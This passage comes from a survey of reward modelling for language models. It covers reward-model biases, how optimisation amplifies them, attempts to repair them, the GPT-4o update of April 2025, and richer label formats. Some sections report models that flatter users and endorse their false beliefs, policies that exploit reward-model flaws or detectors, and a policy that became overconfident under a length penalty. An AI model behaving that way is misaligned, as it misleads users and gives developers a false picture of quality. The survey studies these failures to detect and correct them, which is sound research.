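| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
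| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

With 100 pairs per feature, the last three changes could easily be due to chance. But a slight worsening for structure and agreement would make sense, because the reward models had not overrated either. The feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so training lowers the score that reward models give it, whether or not people like it. The method works where someone already knows that reward models overrate a feature, and here that knowledge came from human judgments on controlled pairs.

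### Biases that remain in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could hold correctness fixed while varying something else.

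To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution of about 180 words with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to 477 words. Padding should not affect whether the correct solution scores higher. It made the correct solution more likely to score higher with the older reward model, but less likely with several of the newer ones. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation went too far.

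All five reward models penalized hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version, although the hedged version is less misleading. Any of these models would give Answer A on cooking at altitude a lower score because it says "probably".

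Fein and colleagues then tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, keeping only questions on which a reward model had ranked the correct answer first. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models ranked that answer first in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the 63% rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. The order of multiple-choice options also affected scores. So did an answer's resemblance to the style of particular language models, although the average correlation was only about 0.1.

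Some of these biases have a simple repair. To find how a reward model represents hedging, for example, the researchers average its internal activations over hedged answers and subtract the average over direct ones. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of each new answer's activation h that lies along it, before the model computes a score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Removing a bias's direction from the reward models' activations reduced the biases for length, hedging and, in most of the models, option order, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. It did not work for agreement, because it made the reward models less likely to endorse the user's claim whether the user was wrong or right. Agreement is good or bad depending on whether the claim is true, and removing one direction can't separate those cases.

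### How optimisation multiplies a small advantage

Optimisation can enlarge a bias even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. The best policy, as before, weights the starting model's answers by exp( r(x, y) / β ). Write t = 1/β for the optimisation pressure, which rises as the drift penalty β falls. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer with bullet points and 0 for one without. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for a given prompt:

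average g after training − average g before = Cov₀(g, eᵗʳ) / E₀[eᵗʳ]

Both the covariance and the average E₀ are taken over the starting model's answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with eᵗʳ, the exponentiated reward. This follows because the best policy reweights answers by eᵗʳ, so the average of g after training is E₀[g eᵗʳ] / E₀[eᵗʳ]. Subtracting E₀[g] gives the covariance of g and eᵗʳ divided by E₀[eᵗʳ].

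For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result can be written in terms of odds. Let m₁ be the average of eᵗʳ among the starting model's answers with the trait and m₀ the average among those without it. Then:

odds of the trait after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Suppose the starting model uses bullet points in 30% of its answers to the altitude question. Suppose also that bullet points add 0.5 to an answer's score and are unrelated to anything else that affects the score. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is then e^(0.5t). At a pressure of t = 4, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, which raises the odds of a bulleted answer from 0.43 to 3.17 and the share of bulleted answers from 30% to 76%.

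| Optimisation pressure t | Share of answers with bullet points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

A Bradley–Terry model would learn an advantage of 0.5 from raters who picked the bulleted version 62% of the time. Although these raters picked the version without bullets 38% of the time, almost every answer has bullet points at a pressure of 8. Training is meant to have this effect on good qualities. If correct answers scored 0.5 higher than incorrect ones, their odds would grow by the same factor. But when a superficial feature such as bullet points earns as much reward as correctness, a wrong answer with bullet points can score as high as a correct one without them.

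The amplification also depends on the starting model. If that model never uses bullet points, the best policy won't either, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that optimisation has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses a false belief.

Under strong optimisation pressure, a few unusually high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every answer without a trait scores 0, while 90% of the answers with it score −0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Answers with the trait are worse on average, at −0.25, and at a pressure of 0.5 their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. At a pressure of 4, the rare high scores raise the share to 99%. A developer who compares only average scores, or tests only light optimisation, would expect the trait to become less common.

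### From raters' agreement to a policy's agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show which kind the raters favour. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the log odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over such pairs, are positive.

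The average log odds can favour one kind of response even when most votes favour the other. Suppose agreement beats correction in 60% of votes on nine pairs out of ten, but in only 1% of votes on the tenth, where the correction is especially clear. The log odds of agreement winning are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, for an average of about −0.1. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction, although agreement wins more votes overall.

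The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts and the correcting answers on the rest, so these reward models did not favour agreement in general.

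The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The starting model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger N means more optimisation pressure. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the average score favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is a good test of whether the gap predicts the direction of the change, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model.

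According to the theory, deducting log(m₁ / m₀) / t from the score of every agreeing answer would keep sycophancy at its starting level. In the bullet-point example, the same formula gives 0.5, which equals the advantage that caused the growth. But applying the correction to sycophancy requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They did not test the correction. The theorem also describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates.

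### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 how much of an apparent improvement could come from longer answers. Reinforcement learning with their WebGPT reward model increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

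One experiment replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest for answers close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with learned reward models did about as well, winning 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. The length-only policy's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard policy's. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. When the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT, and its gain on RLCD almost disappeared. They suggest that the penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more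 descriptive to reach the target length. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may have had their own length bias. Even so, the learned reward did no better than a word count, so it had evidently captured little of what raters knew about the answers.

### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

An obvious response is to penalise length directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues examined. The experiment subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

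| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the repair had worked. Agreement with mistaken users showed no clear change either.

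Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift. The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues call it *bias substitution*, meaning that when training can no longer raise the reward through length, it does so through another feature that the reward model overrates. Dropping hedges both shortens the answer and raises its score. But shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to recall or work out a fact, which would lower accuracy however the reward model scored hedging. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate these explanations.

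Lamparth and colleagues also prove a general limit on how developers can check such repairs. Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Even if they know the true quality of every answer in that set, no measurement on it lets them distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or lowers quality. This is because the effect of a repair depends on which features occur together in the starting model's answers, and the test set may have quite different patterns.

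Their simplest case shows why. Suppose the reward is a sum of several features, including length, and that the features are normally distributed across the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Removing length from the reward changes the optimised policy's average on any other feature by:

−ρt

Here ρ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting model's answers, and t is the optimisation pressure. If the model's confident answers tend to be short, ρ is negative and confidence rises. If its better answers tend to be long, quality falls. The repair would look harmless in a test set where both correlations were zero, which is possible.

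To check whether a repair to the reward model has shifted the bias to other features, developers would need to compare policies trained or selected with the reward before and after the repair, measuring both true quality and features the repair didn't target, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on repairs and found that none reported enough to rule out a shift. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these only Lamparth and colleagues' re-evaluation showed the fall. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track the untargeted features, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on policy quality. The missing evidence doesn't show that the repairs failed, and many may have worked.

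One of the re-evaluated methods estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of general requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. A policy, however, has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than it had been before.

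Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a similar trade-off with a length correction based on the same kind of regression. They used a benchmark that separates pairs in which the better answer is more elaborately styled from pairs in which it is plainer. For one reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% when the better answer was plainer, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the better answer was more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so it did not reveal that the correction had replaced one bias with its opposite.

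Their own method adjusts fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons, chosen because their activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. It mostly avoided this trade-off, though its effects on the benchmarks were small and sometimes negative. Policies trained on labels from the adjusted reward models generally did better. A 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but policies trained on its labels were often no better than those trained on labels from the adjusted smaller models.

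### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

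The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are holistic, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the facts or the flattery. They are not pairwise, because a user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. The person rating an answer is usually also the person whose opinion it supports or challenges.

OpenAI believes the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. The covariance theorem shows how this could happen without a large bias in either signal. Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than others, and user ratings score them 0.5 higher. At a pressure of 4, the main reward alone would cut flattering answers from 10% of the total to 5%. An equal mix of the two signals scores flattering answers 0.15 higher than others,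 which would raise their share to 17% at the same pressure. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

The ratings were only one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may have caused the problem in combination. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Without a published experiment that removes one change at a time, the share of the problem due to the ratings is unknown.

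The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment as the training. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. OpenAI assesses these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users had responded well.

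## What scores, strengths and written reasons add

Raters who judge answers as a whole can do more than pick the better of two: they can score each answer, say how strongly they prefer one, or explain why. Most datasets can't show whether this extra information helps, because datasets with scores also differ from datasets with choices in their prompts, answers and raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) avoided this problem by collecting scores, preference strengths and written reasons for the same answers.

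### The same answers in several formats

For each prompt, three to five raters read two answers and scored each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, including correctness. They then picked one of six options, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. The guidelines ranked following instructions first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. Raters were to search the internet when unsure of a fact. Under these rules, answer B's bullet points on cooking at altitude should not have made up for its false conclusion.

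The researchers trained reward models on different parts of this data, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some learned to predict the helpfulness score. Others learned from the choices, using either the plain Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), or one of two variants that also use strength. Here Δ is the preferred answer's lead in score, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

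margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss comes from Llama 2. The scaled loss weights a strong preference three times as much as a slight one, as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

| What the model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Choices and strengths, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices and strengths, scaled loss | 92.7 |
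| Helpfulness scores, then choices and strengths (scaled loss) | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Choices, with the model naming the winner in words | 90.0 |
| Choices and written reasons, with the model writing both | 88.1 |

Extrapolation added the last 0.4 points to the best result. It moves the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage of training had already moved them. The researchers tried 28 distances and kept the best, so this gain doesn't come from extra information in the labels.

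### Why the gaps were small

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance alone can shift each score by about half a point. The 0.3-point gap between helpfulness scores and strength-weighted choices therefore means little. The 1.5-point gap between helpfulness scores and plain choices is less likely to be due to chance, but it is still modest.

One reason is that the formats contained much of the same information. The same people scored the answers and then compared them, and the strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

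The plain choices were also much better than ordinary preference labels. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments. They discarded 10% of pairs because even these were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This raised a measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Each remaining choice was the consensus of three people who had scored both answers and written a justification. Because the raters did the same work throughout and only the labels given to the models changed, the experiment can't show whether asking for scores or reasons makes raters more careful.

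Comparisons can show differences that scores miss. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and in 45.5% of those the raters consistently preferred one answer. This may explain why training on both scores and comparisons worked best. Conversely, 7.4% of all pairs had different scores but no overall preference.

Some of the 45.5% could be due to chance, because raters weren't allowed to declare a tie. If three raters see no difference and each picks a "slightly better" answer at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time. With five such raters, at least three always agree, and the averaging method would keep those three.

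RewardBench also tests only whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Developers can filter data using scores with a fixed meaning, such as a helpfulness score of 4 for a perfectly helpful answer, but the benchmark gives no credit for them. The best model in the table gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which have no such meaning. Some of the benchmark's answer key also comes from GPT-4. In the hardest chat category, the best model was within about 2 points of a leading rival on the parts labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4.

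Recorded strengths made almost no difference when the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train policies on the choices. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. A policy trained with the best reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE scored 85.0. Its answers were about 45% longer, which may have influenced the judge, but the training method mattered much more than the recorded strengths in this comparison.

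### Why written reasons did not help

The last two models in the table read both answers together and wrote their verdict as text. The one trained to write the raters' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, and the one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The plain Bradley–Terry model also used the raters' choices but scored higher, at 91.5. So the design of the model made as much difference as replacing plain choices with helpfulness scores.

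Wang and colleagues suggest that human explanations may be less effective than letting a model work out for itself why one answer is better. Judging by the results in each category, the problem seems narrower: the raters' way of explaining their choices carried over poorly from general requests to technical ones. Learning to write reasons lowered the score on mathematics and code from 90.9 to 84.9, which accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points lost overall, but raised the score on hard chat comparisons, the category closest to the training data, from 80.0 to 82.2.

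The training method may also have contributed. The model learned to imitate the raters' text token by token, so most of its training went into their wording and very little into the verdict. Training on up to three reasons per pair instead of one did raise the score, from 86.1 to 88.1. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks, with free-form reasons, and that a larger or more structured dataset could give a different result.

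### When scores and comparisons conflict

Scores and choices agree less well when researchers collect them independently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. In a separate task, people compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The preferences implied by the scores conflicted with the direct comparisons on 59.4% of 500 pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater, they conflicted on 58% of 42,000 pairs.

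Most of the human conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With ties counted the same way, scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Much of the conflict between the two formats could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format.

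The models trained on these labels provide better evidence that format has an effect. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the comparison-trained reward model and to 39.2% with the score-trained one. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. Each reward model did better under its own format, although the 0.7-point gap under scoring, measured on 553 prompts, could easily be chance.

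If this pattern is general, models trained on comparisons should have an advantage on RewardBench, because each of its tasks is a comparison. Even so, models trained on helpfulness scores do better on it than models trained on plain choices.

### What the order of preference leaves out

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that choices are the wrong kind of data even when raters make no mistakes. A developer has to pick one policy for all prompts, and a policy that improves on some prompts may get worse on others. Choices show which answer is better on each prompt, but not which prompts matter most.

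Suppose policy A avoids a dangerous medical error that policy B makes, and this is worth 100 units. B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 units overall. If the medical difference were trivial, worth only 0.1 units, B would be better by 0.3, yet the three choices would be the same. Any method that uses only the choices must pick the same policy in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Whitfill and Slocum prove the general result this way, and it holds for any number of such choices.

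The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often raters pick each answer, but that frequency may be a poor measure of importance. An obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice will each lead nearly everyone to prefer the other answer, so the model assigns the two preferences about the same strength.

The argument matters only if training has to accept worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. If one policy could give the best answer to every prompt, the order of preference would be enough to identify it. In practice, training does seem to involve such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, the loss on 27% of them was higher than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

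Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Training then fits the difference in reward to the stated amount w:

loss = ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w )²

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments on answers from Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. Raters said this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum also rescaled each rater's amounts to have the same spread, which removes any real difference in how much raters care overall. One high-value pair contrasts a full answer about data structures with the text "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Some of the strongest preferences may therefore concern failures that would show up in any label format.

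The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which policy they preferred overall. Training on the payment amounts favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The result is good evidence that preference strength helps with trade-offs, although the same people supplied both the amounts and the overall preferences.

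In a simulation, training on exact differences in reward gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. But those labels had no noise, so this was a best case. The last experiment used the real payment data to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payment amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
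| The same, weighted by payment amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which pairs differed in substance and which in style. The payment amounts did not make the policy more accurate overall, and it was barely better than chance with or without them. They did make it right more often on pairs that raters cared about, and less often on pairs that differed in style. That is the right direction for developers who worry about polish outweighing accuracy, but the gain on substance is small.

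Payment amounts, like response times, can't correct a mistaken preference. If a rater mistakenly prefers answer B and offers a lot of money for it, training pushes the model harder towards B's false conclusion.

### Learning what the grades mean

Most graded labels use words such as "slightly better" instead of amounts of money, and the margin and scaled losses need a developer to decide what number each grade is worth. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn this from the data using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let s be answer A's lead in reward over answer B, and let each grade k in A's favour have a threshold ζₖ. Then:

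P(A gets grade k or higher) = σ(s − ζₖ)

Suppose the threshold is 1 for "better" and 2.5 for "much better", and A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's. The probability of at least "better" is 62% and that of "much better" is 27%, which leaves 35% for exactly "better". Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. In the simplest version, the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A.

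A reward model trained this way on the HelpSteer2 data made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. When it erred, it scored the wrong answer 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for the plain model. Some of the reduction in this gap may come from a smaller range of scores, because the method penalises large thresholds.

The advantage over simpler ways of using strength is less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks, and the mirrored version had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations. With one starting model, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench against 75.7% for the scaled loss, but with another it scored 77.9% against 80.0%. Performance hardly changed when the researchers moved every label by one grade, so the exact grade seems to matter little for picking the better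 answer.

A different kind of ordinal label gives each answer an absolute level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 9. The model learns to score answers labelled "good" from 7 to 9, "normal" from 4 to 6, and "bad" from 1 to 3. If both answers to the altitude question were wrong, both could be labelled "bad".

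These labels mainly improved how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the average gap between the two fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Its accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark with verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. An AI system assigned most of the levels for general data, with light manual correction, and the paper suggests that this added noise. On role-play conversations, which people labeled more carefully, the levels improved every measure.

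### Choices, error flags and reasons together

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of label for a task where raters' views partly define what is correct. An AI agent with access to someone's emails, calendar and other records has to write a message without revealing anything inappropriate. For 1,350 pairs of messages, 599 people chose the better one, flagged whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something useful, and explained their judgments.

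The researchers trained a reward model on the choices and leak flags, then used it to judge new messages without any human comments. They also gave a language model with no further training all the labels and reasons for the current prompt and asked it to compare new messages directly. The table shows how often small agents trained with each reward neither leaked nor omitted information.

| Agent | Before training | Reward model trained on choices and leak flags | Judge shown all labels and reasons |
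|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge's success depended on the human labels, because the same language model without them made the agents worse. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because the judge was also given the omission flags and comments on the exact prompt it was judging. The trained reward model had neither, and its agents left out useful information in about 60% of messages, compared with about 50% for the judge's agents. The missing omission flags could explain much of that difference. The final evaluation also used language models that had been given human comments on the test prompts, which may favour agents trained with a similar judge.

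### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Written reasons can also show whether a reward model prefers an answer for the same reasons people do. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human justifications from HelpSteer3 into separate points. They asked 19 language models to compare the same answers and give their five main reasons, then measured the share of the human points that appeared among each model's reasons.

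One prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, though B didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. The reasons given by o3, the larger model, included three of the expert's four points, while those given by o3-mini included none and instead cited B's emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

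Across the whole test, o3-mini picked the right answer about as often as o3 but found almost 50% fewer of the points people had made. Even the best models found only around 40% of them. A model's other reasons may still have been sound, but the o3-mini example is more worrying because a false claim about length would have received the same praise.

Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

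reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (match with human reasons)

The match is higher when the model puts the human points near the top of its list. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the match is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. A correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. Training this way raised accuracy by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another compared with training on verdicts alone, and raised the share of human points found from 25% to 37%.

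In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues use a less strict rule, which gives 1 point for a correct verdict and a bonus if the main reasons also match the human critique. Both models they tested did better with this rule than with training on verdicts alone. On 49 examples, having the human critique for comparison raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at judging whether a model's critique was sound from 49% to 86%.

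These results seem to contradict HelpSteer2-Preference, where reasons lowered the score. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 model had to reproduce the raters' text, while the 2026 models wrote their own reasoning and earned more reward when it covered the raters' points. The newer models could therefore keep their own way of checking mathematics or code. This explanation remains untested, because the newer work also used different data and starting models, and no experiment has changed only the training method.

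Written reasons are expensive to collect, and few datasets include them. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used it on pairs labelled only with a choice. This worked about as well as training with human critiques for every pair. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human critiques and applies them to pairs that have none. This consistently improved results on seven reward-model benchmarks, as well as the policies trained afterwards.

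Methods that turn raters' written reasons into criteria also spread the raters' mistakes. If a rater prefers answer B because they wrongly believe food cooks faster at high altitude, a criterion based on that reason could mislead the reward model on other questions about boiling. But a developer who reads the reason can see the false belief and discard the label.

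## What marking specific errors or separate criteria adds

When a rater explains a choice in their own words, the developer has to work out which part of the answer the explanation concerns. With fine-grained feedback, the rater instead marks the faulty sentence and picks the type of fault from a list, or judges the answer on one criterion at a time. In answer B on cooking at altitude, the rater would mark the conclusion that food is ready sooner as a factual error and leave the correct sentence about boiling unmarked.

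### From marked errors to a reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark three types of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that are wrong or that the supplied sources don't support; and missing information. A separate reward model learns to recognise each type. The relevance model judges every part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, the factual model judges every sentence, and the completeness model judges the whole answer. At each token, the policy then receives:

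reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ − β log( π / π₀ )

R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the outputs of the three reward models, and each is zero except at the last token of the text it covers. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and the last term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the starting model. The relevance and factual models give −1 if they detect an error and +1 otherwise.

Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts. If the reward models judge correctly and each sentence has only one part, three sentences that might appear in answer B would earn:

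| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water comes to the boil sooner at altitude. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| So your pasta will be ready sooner. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Pasta comes in many shapes. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

An ordinary reward model would give B a single number after its last word. Here the false sentence earns 1 point less than the true one before it, and the policy receives that penalty as soon as the sentence ends. One weakness of adding rewards up is that a policy could gain by adding more remarks like the one about pasta shapes in the table, which is irrelevant but still earns 0.2 because it is true.

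### Three error types against one overall preference

Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary preference labels on questions that came with Wikipedia passages containing the facts. The same pool of 15 workers, selected with a qualification test, provided both kinds of label for about 2,800 questions. The policy was T5-large, a language model that was small even for 2023.

Each task took a worker about six minutes per question. In the preference task, workers compared all six pairs among four answers, with ties allowed. In the marking task, they read one answer, marked its errors, identified passage sentences containing information the answer lacked, and rewrote the answer to correct every fault. In both tasks, they could see an answer written by a person, which raters of new prompts don't have.

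The two tasks could return similar amounts of information. Four answers can be ranked in 75 ways if ties count, so six consistent pairwise verdicts carry at most 6.2 bits. The marks used for training include about 5.4 relevance labels, 1.8 factual labels and one completeness label per answer, which together carry at most about 8 bits, not counting the rewritten answer. The larger difference is that each mark specifies a criterion and a place, which the reward model has to infer from a preference.

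Workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but two workers agreed on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. These rates look much higher than those for overall preferences, though two workers will often agree by chance when one label is common. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

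The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while the reward model for overall preference predicted 57.2%. Both used the Bradley–Terry loss, and the completeness model had fewer than half as many training pairs (6,821 against 14,981). However, workers chose the preferred answers themselves, whereas a program labeled which of two answers was more complete by measuring how well each one's source sentences matched those of the worker's corrected answer. A program applies the same rule every time, which makes its labels easier to predict, so the narrower question may not explain the whole gap.

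| Measure | Starting model | Trained on overall preferences | Trained on marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parts without relevance errors | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences without factual errors | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |

The reward models produced these percentages, which favours the policy trained on them. But human evaluators found the same pattern for facts, and also found that training on overall preferences made answers less relevant. On completeness, they preferred the policy trained on marked errors for 19.5% of 200 questions and the policy trained on overall preferences for 9.5%. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

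The result for overall quality is weaker. Evaluators rated the policy trained on marked errors better than the one trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur over a quarter of the time. Still, the policy trained on overall preferences showed no advantage in overall quality, even though it was trained on that judgment.

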